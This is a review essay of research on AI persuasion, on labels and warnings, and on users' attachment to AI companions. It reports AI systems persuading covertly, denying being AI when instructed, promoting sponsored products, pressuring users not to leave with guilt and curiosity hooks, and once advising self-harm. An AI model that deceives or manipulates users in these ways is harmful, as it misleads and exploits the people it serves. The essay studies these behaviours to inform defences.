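In most of these experiments, people had a conversation designed to persuade them. A more common fear is that a chatbot people use every day could argue for a position without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

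Eight weeks of covert argument, the method people might fear more, moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only when its subject came up, and few people often discuss one particular economic policy with a chatbot. A secret instruction about something users ask about constantly, such as which product to buy, would have many more chances to influence them. A shift of one point could also matter in a close vote if one company's chatbot produced it across a whole country. Still, given this result, it is hard to argue that a large effect in a nine-minute experiment must grow into a huge one over months of ordinary use.

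### Changing what people do

Researchers usually measure what people say they think, which may not reliably predict what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

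These effects are large, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. Getting people to plan when and how they would act produced more signatures, and a mixture of all the strategies produced the most. With so few strategies to compare, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship between changing opinions and getting signatures.

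The AI seems to have changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. Someone confident that no machine could change their politics may be right, and still sign, donate or share something because a chatbot asked. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot could get someone to change their vote or refuse a vaccine.

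### Getting people to talk

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from then accepting it, because a conversation can't persuade people who never have it. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to take part.

A chatbot can persuade a larger share of its audience than an advertisement does and still win fewer supporters, if fewer people agree to talk with it. In Chen, Kalla and Le's later experiments, chatbots arguing about student fees for illegal immigrants persuaded 20% of people, while a short campaign video persuaded 13.5%. But suppose a campaign can contact 100,000 voters. If 2% of them agree to talk with its chatbot and it persuades a fifth of those, the campaign gains 400 supporters. If 60,000 of them see an advertisement that persuades 1% of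 them, it gains 600. These response rates are invented, but they show why a campaign might prefer to buy advertisements even when its chatbot is more persuasive.

Recruiting an audience is less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot people already choose to use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. But the company would have to either argue openly and risk annoying its users, or argue covertly, which had a small effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

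There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside of experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI's persuasive abilities carried over to the real world, their effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. Shortly before the November elections, CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. The lack of visible effects is evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but a shift of a point or two would be hard to detect in an election result, and anyone who had caused it covertly would have good reason to hide it.

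## Labels and warnings tested on adults

An AI label identifies a message or speaker as AI but gives no information about its aims. A motive warning informs people that an AI may be set up to persuade them or may present evidence selectively. For example, a mattress shop could put the label "You are chatting with an AI" above its chat window, or the warning "We have instructed this assistant to recommend our own mattresses".

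Lawmakers have mostly chosen labels. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the EU's AI Act requires them, and that two US bills with similar rules, introduced in 2023, failed to pass in Congress.

### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

People deal with salespeople partly by working out what the salespeople want. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) made this skill central to the theory of advertising. Persuasion knowledge is in effect a folk theory of persuasion, made up of a person's beliefs about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and about how to cope.

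In the model, a sale is a kind of game in which both sides pursue their own goals. A shopper may take a compliment on a jacket as friendliness until they remember that the sales assistant earns commission. The compliment then looks like a tactic, and the shopper can discount it, argue back, or buy the jacket anyway because it fits. The shopper's response changes only once they recognize the attempt to persuade them. Many people think of AI as neutral, so they may never recognize a chatbot's attempt, and an AI label would not help them do so.

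Psychologists studied warnings about persuasion, which they call forewarnings, long before chatbots existed. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of many studies in two meta-analyses. When the topic mattered to people, or when they went on to hear the appeal, a warning led them to strengthen their own views and resist. But on topics they cared less about, people who expected an appeal shifted their views toward it before hearing it. They may have wanted to avoid seeming easily persuaded.

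### What AI labels do

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI had written every message, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. Some participants read that an expert AI model had generated the message, some read that a human policy expert had written it, and some saw no author label. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

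Most people believed the labels (94.6% of those told the author was AI and 89.3% of those told it was human). The messages shifted views by 9.74 points on average. Messages labeled as AI-written shifted views 1.04 points less than those labeled as human-written, but that difference could easily be chance. The AI label and no label differed by only 0.11 points. The AI label could still have reduced persuasion by a point or so without the experiment detecting it. Among older people, messages labeled as AI-written shifted views about 3 points less than those labeled as human-written.

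Lu, Tormala and Duhachek had found people more receptive to an opposing argument when they thought AI had written it. Gallegos and colleagues may have got a different result because they chose little-discussed policies that do not divide the public. With no obvious opponent to distrust, readers had no reason to favor an AI author over a human one.

A label also cannot do much if people already know what it tells them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began requiring that chatbot users know they are dealing with AI. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 with a label before the chat and a banner throughout. Nearly everyone in the labeled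 group remembered the label, but at least 98% of the unlabeled group also knew they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabeled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

Labels reduce belief more for images than for written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. People treat a photograph as a record of an event, so learning that AI made it removes the main reason to believe it, whereas an argument for a new tax can be just as good whoever wrote it.

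Earlier research on labeled text gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not reliably show how much it changes their attitudes.

### Asking the machine what it is

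Fraudsters will not label their chatbots as AI, so users may have to ask. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should say it is an AI whenever someone asks directly, even while playing a character. It could still answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", because an AI can be a maths tutor.

Researchers asked six models in text, in 20 ways, whether they were human or AI, with questions such as "Are you a human?" As ordinary assistants, most of the models nearly always said they were AI. Giving them a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the rate to below 50% for most of them. When the researchers instructed them never to admit to being AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a rule to always disclose it when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

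The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and newer models may be more honest. Each test was a single question in English. Still, a "yes" from a chatbot settles the matter, but a "no" is very weak evidence. Someone who expects a machine to admit the truth when asked could become more confident in a false belief after hearing "no".

### Warnings about motive

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to hide its goal. The chatbot then moved people in this group by 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two groups. The chatbot was the same in all three groups and had no information about which notice a person had seen.

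People in this group became more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they argued back more. They did not become noticeably angrier, and after the required part of the chat they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The experiment cannot show which part of the notice worked. An order to hide the goal could put people off even if they did not object to the goal itself.

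A general warning about LLMs doesn't require the persuader's cooperation, which is useful because a campaign that wants to deceive people will not publish its instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a 57-word warning, which takes perhaps 15 seconds to read, on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning explains that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they make honest mistakes, and that they can also have motives beyond giving accurate information. It adds that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs may emphasize one side of an issue.

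In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Some of them saw a specific warning, which also said that the AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the statement they were about to discuss. The table shows how much less people who saw a warning moved in the AI's direction than people who saw none.

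| Experiment and warning | Reduction, in points out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First, general | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Second, general | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Second, specific | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

The general and specific warnings in the second experiment had effects of almost the same size, although only the specific one met the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046, versus p = 0.053 for the general one). Naming the AI's direction added no detectable protection, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a point or two.

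The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.83 points out of 100, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2.35 points to a small rise. So people seem to have become warier of the conversation without losing much trust in generative AI in general.

### How much is "half"?

Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% across both experiments. They also report a reduction of 2.06 points, while people who saw no warning moved by 8.42 points on average. That is a reduction of 24%, about half the reported percentage.

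An invented example shows how the same data can produce both.

| | Movement without warning | Movement with warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points, or 50% |
| Death penalty | 12 points | 9 points | 3 points, or 25% |

A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise results. Suppose far more people discussed housing, so that it counts for 90% of the pooled result. Pooling the percentages gives 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 25%, or 47.5%. Pooling the points gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3, or 2.1 points. The average movement without a warning, counting both topics equally, is 8 points, and 2.1 is 26% of that. This 26% is misleading because it comes from dividing a reduction that is mostly from housing by a movement that is mostly from the death penalty.

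Something similar probably happened in the real data. The first experiment had about 500 people for each combination of warning and strategy, while the second had only about 27 for each combination of warning and topic, so the pooled figure of 2.06 points is close to the first experiment's 1.81. The 8.42 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34. Percentages can also mislead, because a one-point reduction looks large as a percentage on a topic where people barely moved in the first place.

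Some of the 8.42-point shift may not be persuasion. The AI argued against each participant's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. If this explains part of the shift, the warning blocked a larger share of the real persuasion than the raw points indicate.

The warning therefore reduced the effect by about two points out of 100, and calling that "half" is reasonable but shaky. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's "half" is easier to interpret because it comes from comparing 12.6 points with 6.3 among people who discussed the same issues.

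### Political bias and a training game

A warning can also describe the chatbot as biased, like the messages that called ChatGPT politically biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief they held that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The AI argued for the economists' view and had instructions not to deceive.

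Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had donated to help reelect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both facts were true, but the researchers chose which one to show based on the reader's party, so the warning against bias was itself selective persuasion.

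Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder message and by 0.86 after the stronger one, a drop 28% smaller than without a warning. Among people who had strongly held the belief, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger message. People who read the stronger message also wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening.

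A fourth group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a preprint, reports that this message changed the result by only 0.026 points. Orchinik and Rand's general warning may have worked better because it mentions motives and manipulation, while this one resembles the disclaimers people already see under chat windows. The comparison is loose, though, because the topics and measures differed.

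Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried education instead of a warning. In their 15-minute game, LLMimic, people act out the training of a language model by picking the next word, imitating model answers and choosing between two replies to earn a reward. The game also covers stereotypes, emotional appeals and how a model tailors its arguments. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

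Afterward, an AI asked each of the 274 participants to donate to Save the Children, asked them for money with no good cause, or steered them toward a particular hotel. Players of the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the AI. Odds are the number of people who go along divided by the number who don't, so if half of the comparison group had gone along, about 37% of players would have. The true effect could be much smaller, since the interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds. Participants also knew that the money was not real.

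The game raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Because the game taught people about persuasion as well as training, it is unclear whether understanding the machine helped.

| What people received | Time or effort | Effect on persuasion | Effect on trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | A glance | None detected | Not reported; no change in warmth toward the chatbot |
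| Label and the AI's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | A card to read | Movement of 6.3 points instead of 12.6 | Not reported; people felt colder toward the chatbot |
| General motive warning (Orchinik and Rand) | 57 words | 46% less movement | No significant fall |
| Political-bias warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | A short text and a photograph | 28% less movement | Small fall |
| LLMimic (Fan and colleagues) | About 15 minutes | 42% lower odds | Fell no more than after the video |

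The percentages in the table are not comparable, because they describe attitudes in some rows and decisions in another, and no experiment has compared these methods directly. On present evidence, the general warning is the most worthwhile because it takes almost no time or effort. LLMimic would have to protect people much better or for much longer to justify the extra quarter of an hour.

### Where warnings failed

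Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book to keep. They randomly picked a fifth of the catalog to be sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When a chatbot promoted those books without any notice, 61.2% of people chose one, and fewer than one in four reported noticing any bias. When participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw "Sponsored" next to them, 55.5% still chose one, a difference that could be due to chance.

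This was a motive warning, and the products it concerned were also labeled. It may have failed because the choice mattered little. A reader choosing between two unfamiliar novels has no opinion to defend, unlike a voter asked about the death penalty, and loses nothing by taking the sponsored one. That explanation would fit Wood and Quinn's finding that warnings produce more resistance on topics people care about. It would also mean that motive warnings are weakest in shopping, where companies have an obvious reason to use persuasive chatbots.

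Warnings also failed when the AI helped people write. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the summary of an experiment in which an assistant suggested biased text to people writing about social issues. Their attitudes moved toward the AI's position, and warning them before or after made no difference. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, this may be because people end up writing the biased view themselves. Even after a warning, it is harder to argue with a sentence one has just written than with a chatbot.

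Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes. That may be why the warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, where the conversations were about conspiracy theories.

### Accurate arguments, time and repetition

A warning that makes people resist everything an AI argues will also make them resist accurate corrections. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning made a chatbot less successful at correcting misconceptions. LLMimic also lowered the overall success of the three requests, two of which the researchers considered ethical. Among those who paid, players gave more than the comparison group to the charity and less to the AI with no good cause. This is weak evidence of discernment, because the groups were small and the money was imaginary.

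Nobody has run the equivalent test on Orchinik and Rand's warning, which was tested on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. The test would need an AI that argues for true claims with some people and false claims with others. If the AI normally shifts belief by 10 points for both kinds of claim, and a warning cuts both shifts to 5, the warning has made people harder to persuade but no better at telling true from false. A useful warning might cut the shift to 3 points for false claims and leave it at 9 for true ones.

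*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubted headlines with this label even when they were true or a human had written them. In another study, reported by The Debrief, disclosing AI authorship made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

Training people to recognize manipulation may work better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments on inoculation, in which people see weakened examples of a misleading technique in advance. Inoculation helped them tell reliable from unreliable material without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies, people who had learned to spot emotional manipulation became no better at judging truth unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and headlines rather than conversations.

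Researchers don't know how long the effect of a motive warning lasts. All the experiments on warnings and LLMimic described here measured persuasion in the same session, usually within minutes. Someone who reads a warning in January may forget it before a chatbot brings up an election in November.

No one has tested whether people tire of these warnings, though there is good reason to expect it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, cites a 2016 paper on why the brain gets used to computer security warnings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the same possibility for their own notice. A general warning on every chatbot would mostly appear in conversations where nobody had told the AI to persuade, such as those about recipes or homework, so people could reasonably learn to skip it.

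Showing a warning only on chatbots known to persuade might keep it noticeable, but could make other chatbots look safe. In the same way, marking some false news stories as false makes people more inclined to believe unmarked false ones. A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to persuade would then benefit from the warnings on other companies' chatbots.

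## AI companions and the belief that knowing it is a program protects

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Users rarely need a label telling them it is an AI, because they downloaded an app that advertises one and often designed the character themselves. People may naturally assume that knowing a companion is software prevents it from deceiving or hurting them.

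No survey seems to have measured how many people believe that knowing a companion is a program protects them, but there is a good deal of evidence on whether it does. Asking users what they think a companion is doesn't settle the question, because they can know it is a program and still be wrong about why it sent a message or how long it will last. Even users who are right about all of that can be miserable when the companion disappears, just as people cry over characters in films.

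### How a companion simulates a relationship

*The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) describes companion apps that let users choose a face, a hairstyle and a personality. The companion recalls personal details, sends texts and voice notes unprompted, shares "selfies" and describes its emotions. Users can buy it virtual flowers, chocolates or cars.

An ordinary LLM can do most of this with some extra software. The persona can be a set of hidden instructions, and the memory can be a set of saved notes. If a user mentions a job interview, the app can store the date, and a timer can prompt the model on the evening of the interview to ask how it went. Nobody was thinking of the user, but the message is one a thoughtful friend might have sent.

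Companies that make AI companion apps have an interest in keeping the conversation going. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people keep using the app. Some people also treat ChatGPT as a companion, although OpenAI markets it as a general assistant.

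### What people believe about AI minds

Most people doubt that today's AI feels anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers about subjective experience, the ability to perceive or feel things from a single point of view. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had it was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. For 2100, the medians were 60% and 70%.

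A survey by psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming seems to show otherwise. They had 300 Americans read a short description of ChatGPT and say what mental states it might have, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Only a third believed that it had no subjective experience, according to TrendWatching. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something has not ruled it out, so the two surveys may not disagree much. Headlines such as University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes* present openness to the possibility as belief.

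In the survey, people who were more familiar with ChatGPT were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Using a chatbot may make it seem more conscious, or people who already see it that way may enjoy using it more. Either way, the survey doesn't support the idea that this belief fades as people get used to chatbots.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked which jobs an AI could do as well as a human without having subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI therapist would need subjective experience, but most researchers did not. A person who shares the public's view and finds a chatbot as comforting as a therapist has a reason to conclude that it feels something. That conclusion doesn't follow if a model can learn to comfort people from written examples alone.

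### Telling people it is a machine

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* tested whether a short video could change such beliefs. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three shared a narrator, an introduction and an account of how LLMs learn from data. One then presented LLMs as machines by explaining how they generate text, another as tools for certain tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions of their own.

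Participants then rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw the companion video gave cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, an average of 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. They gave emotional capacities an average of 2.15, compared with 1.62. Even 2.15 is near the bottom of the scale, so the video did not persuade most people that LLMs have feelings.

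The machine video did not lower people's ratings compared with no video. Ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale, but ratings of cognitive capacities could have fallen much further.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* repeated its experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants, and the companion video had the same effect. This time people also answered eight two-option factual questions, reading a response from a fictitious LLM called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People followed Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. But the machine video made people more alert to contradictions. Its viewers followed the contradictory responses 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all the groups.

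This kind of alertness would do little to help the user of an AI companion, because a statement like "I missed you today" may be false without contradicting itself.

Working with Theta also lowered ratings of LLMs' cognitive capacities among people who had seen the companion or tool video. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used LLMs more were more inclined to believe they have minds. Here, use seems to have weakened that belief, perhaps because Theta contradicted itself so often. A companion that mostly listens and sympathizes gives people fewer chances to notice contradictions.

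### Replika in 2023

Subscribers to the companion app Replika could choose whether their AI companion would be a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 101 users from Replika's Reddit communities to rate their relationships. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member.

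In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things forever and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their Replika as at losing their favorite app or car. But on how much they would mourn, Replika scored 64, compared with 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. This suggests that users were describing something other than annoyance at losing a good product. However, they were keen users, whom the researchers found with help from Replika's chief executive, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

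Many Replika users had already been through a real loss. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could see sexual content. In response, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay worldwide, which users had paid for. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject." Luka had not warned users, who did not know why the change had happened or whether it would last. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

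A later analysis by De Freitas's team compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. The 2024 paper had found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise. But the angriest users were probably the most likely to post, so these percentages do not describe Replika's users as a whole.

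Users often wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". They could feel this way without mistaking it for a person. They had expected its personality to stay the same, and had not expected that a regulator's complaint in Italy could change overnight how a companion in Ohio behaved.

### GPT-4o in 2025 and after

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

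*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public. Still, the wording shows that some users knew their companion was a model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and another wrote of GPT-4o that "he's not just LLM, code to me."

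These users had a fairly accurate mental model of the technology. They knew that the character they talked to depended on a particular model version, and that keeping the same name and chat window would not bring it back. Someone with a vaguer idea of ChatGPT might have noticed only that it seemed less friendly.

Users who knew they were talking to a program could still be wrong about how much control they had. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2025, after GPT-4o had returned, that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A user could therefore select GPT-4o, start to talk about something painful and get a reply from a different model.

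Many users objected to losing the choice as well as the companion. In Lai's sample, half of the posts that used words such as "forced" also made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts used such words, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This is good evidence that most people had moved on, but 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people, and usage figures don't measure how much any of them minded losing it.

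### When people know the end is coming

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, and two Chinese companies also announced their shutdown dates in advance. The chatbots Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features on July 15, 2026, when new Chinese rules banning AI services that induce emotional dependence took effect. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports an interview with Li, a 24-year-old student who had talked with an agent based on a video game character, sometimes for five hours or more a day. She understood the legal and business reasons for the shutdown, but said it felt like a breakup.

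Another user, Cheng Yu, runs a hotpot restaurant and told her companion, Ai Rui, about her day when she finished work after midnight. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "My AI lover disappeared this summer", reports that she knew the shutdown date but had never seriously thought about the parting. On the last evening she told him to wait for her to come home, and received a system notice that the agent no longer existed. A month later she was so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and did not notice.

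The same article quotes users who denied emotional dependence and said they were defending their digital property. Some may have meant it, since they had spent years writing these characters. But the rules targeted emotional dependence, so users also had a reason to deny it publicly, because admitting to it would have strengthened the case for the shutdown.

People's ideas about what a companion is also affect what they do when it ends. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on the closure of an app called Soulmate. Users who thought their companion was portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users wrote instructions to preserve their companion's behavior through model updates. Knowing that a companion is software is useful in these cases because people can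 then try to preserve it.

### Saying goodbye

When someone says goodbye to an AI companion, the app has a chance to prolong the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones. People who only want to stop using a tool close the window, so these users were treating the chatbot as someone to be polite to.

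The researchers then tested six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app. Two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to make the user stay.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
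| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and including it lowers the figure to 31%. The test also does not show that anyone designed these replies. Models learn from stories and scripts in which lovers beg each other to stay, so a character written to be possessive will probably produce clingy goodbyes. But Flourish shows that a company can avoid such goodbyes, and the other companies would profit from keeping them.

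To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants knew Jessie was an AI. They could leave as soon as they saw the reply or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
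| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

The most effective reply worked by making people curious. In the conversations that the researchers read closely, everyone who continued after the hint wanted to know what Jessie had to say. People did not report enjoying the chat more, and the researchers found no sign that guilt kept them there. Many who received the other replies stayed only to repeat, often politely, that they were leaving. Even after the reply about grabbing their arm, 44% of those who wrote back were polite.

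One participant answered Jessie's plea with "you're going to stop existing lol", as one would hope from someone who knows Jessie is a program, but also wrote another message.

The effect was small in absolute terms, since even the best hook held people for less than two minutes, but a companion can use a hook every night. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment required it, so they had less reason to leave than someone who has to be somewhere. Talking for five minutes beforehand instead of fifteen made no detectable difference, so the hook did not need a long relationship to work.

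In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and judged the company behind it. The description of grabbing the user's arm and the plea made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others. The hint had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that listened only to complaints would therefore have no reason to remove the hint, its most effective way of keeping users in the conversation.

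### Comfort and loneliness

People who know that a companion is a program may still take comfort in it, just as they may still grieve over it. Replika users in several studies reported feeling less lonely, and some reported fewer suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, but De Freitas and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them exposed to what the company does.

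The evidence on longer use is more mixed. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users, from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. Afterward they wrote more about relationships, but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than similar people who did not use it. The researchers tried to rule out other causes, but users they interviewed had often turned to a companion after a bereavement or breakup, and people in that position may get worse with or without an app.

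A companion can also give dangerous advice. Scientific American reports that when a user once asked Replika about cutting themselves with a razor, it replied that they should. That happened before the app used today's LLMs, and the company has since said it trained its models to respond more safely.

The opposite error is to assume that anyone who talks to a companion is addicted. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found personally meaningful bonds, but not enough evidence to call them true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Someone who chats with a companion for ten minutes before bed may get much the same from it as from a favorite television series.

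### Tool, character, pet, friend or salesman

People compare companions to more familiar things, and each comparison prepares them for some events and not for others.

| A companion is like… | What this predicts | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | errors, updates and an end to support | grief when it changes, and the urge to say goodbye |
| a fictional character | strong feelings about someone who does not exist | a character that answers the user personally and can ask them to stay |
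| a pet | comfort, routine and mourning | persuasion, and a company that may keep what the user confides |
| a friend | sympathy and a feeling of being heard | a business that earns more the longer the user stays |
| a salesman | hooks, flattery and paid upgrades | real comfort, and a company that withdraws something its customers love |

People who believe that knowing a companion is a program will keep them from getting attached are thinking of it as a tool. They don't expect to miss it any more than they would miss a calculator, so they may not notice that they have started to arrange their evenings around a chatbot. Thinking of the companion as a tool is still the best way to understand GPT-4o's retirement, because software companies routinely retire old products.

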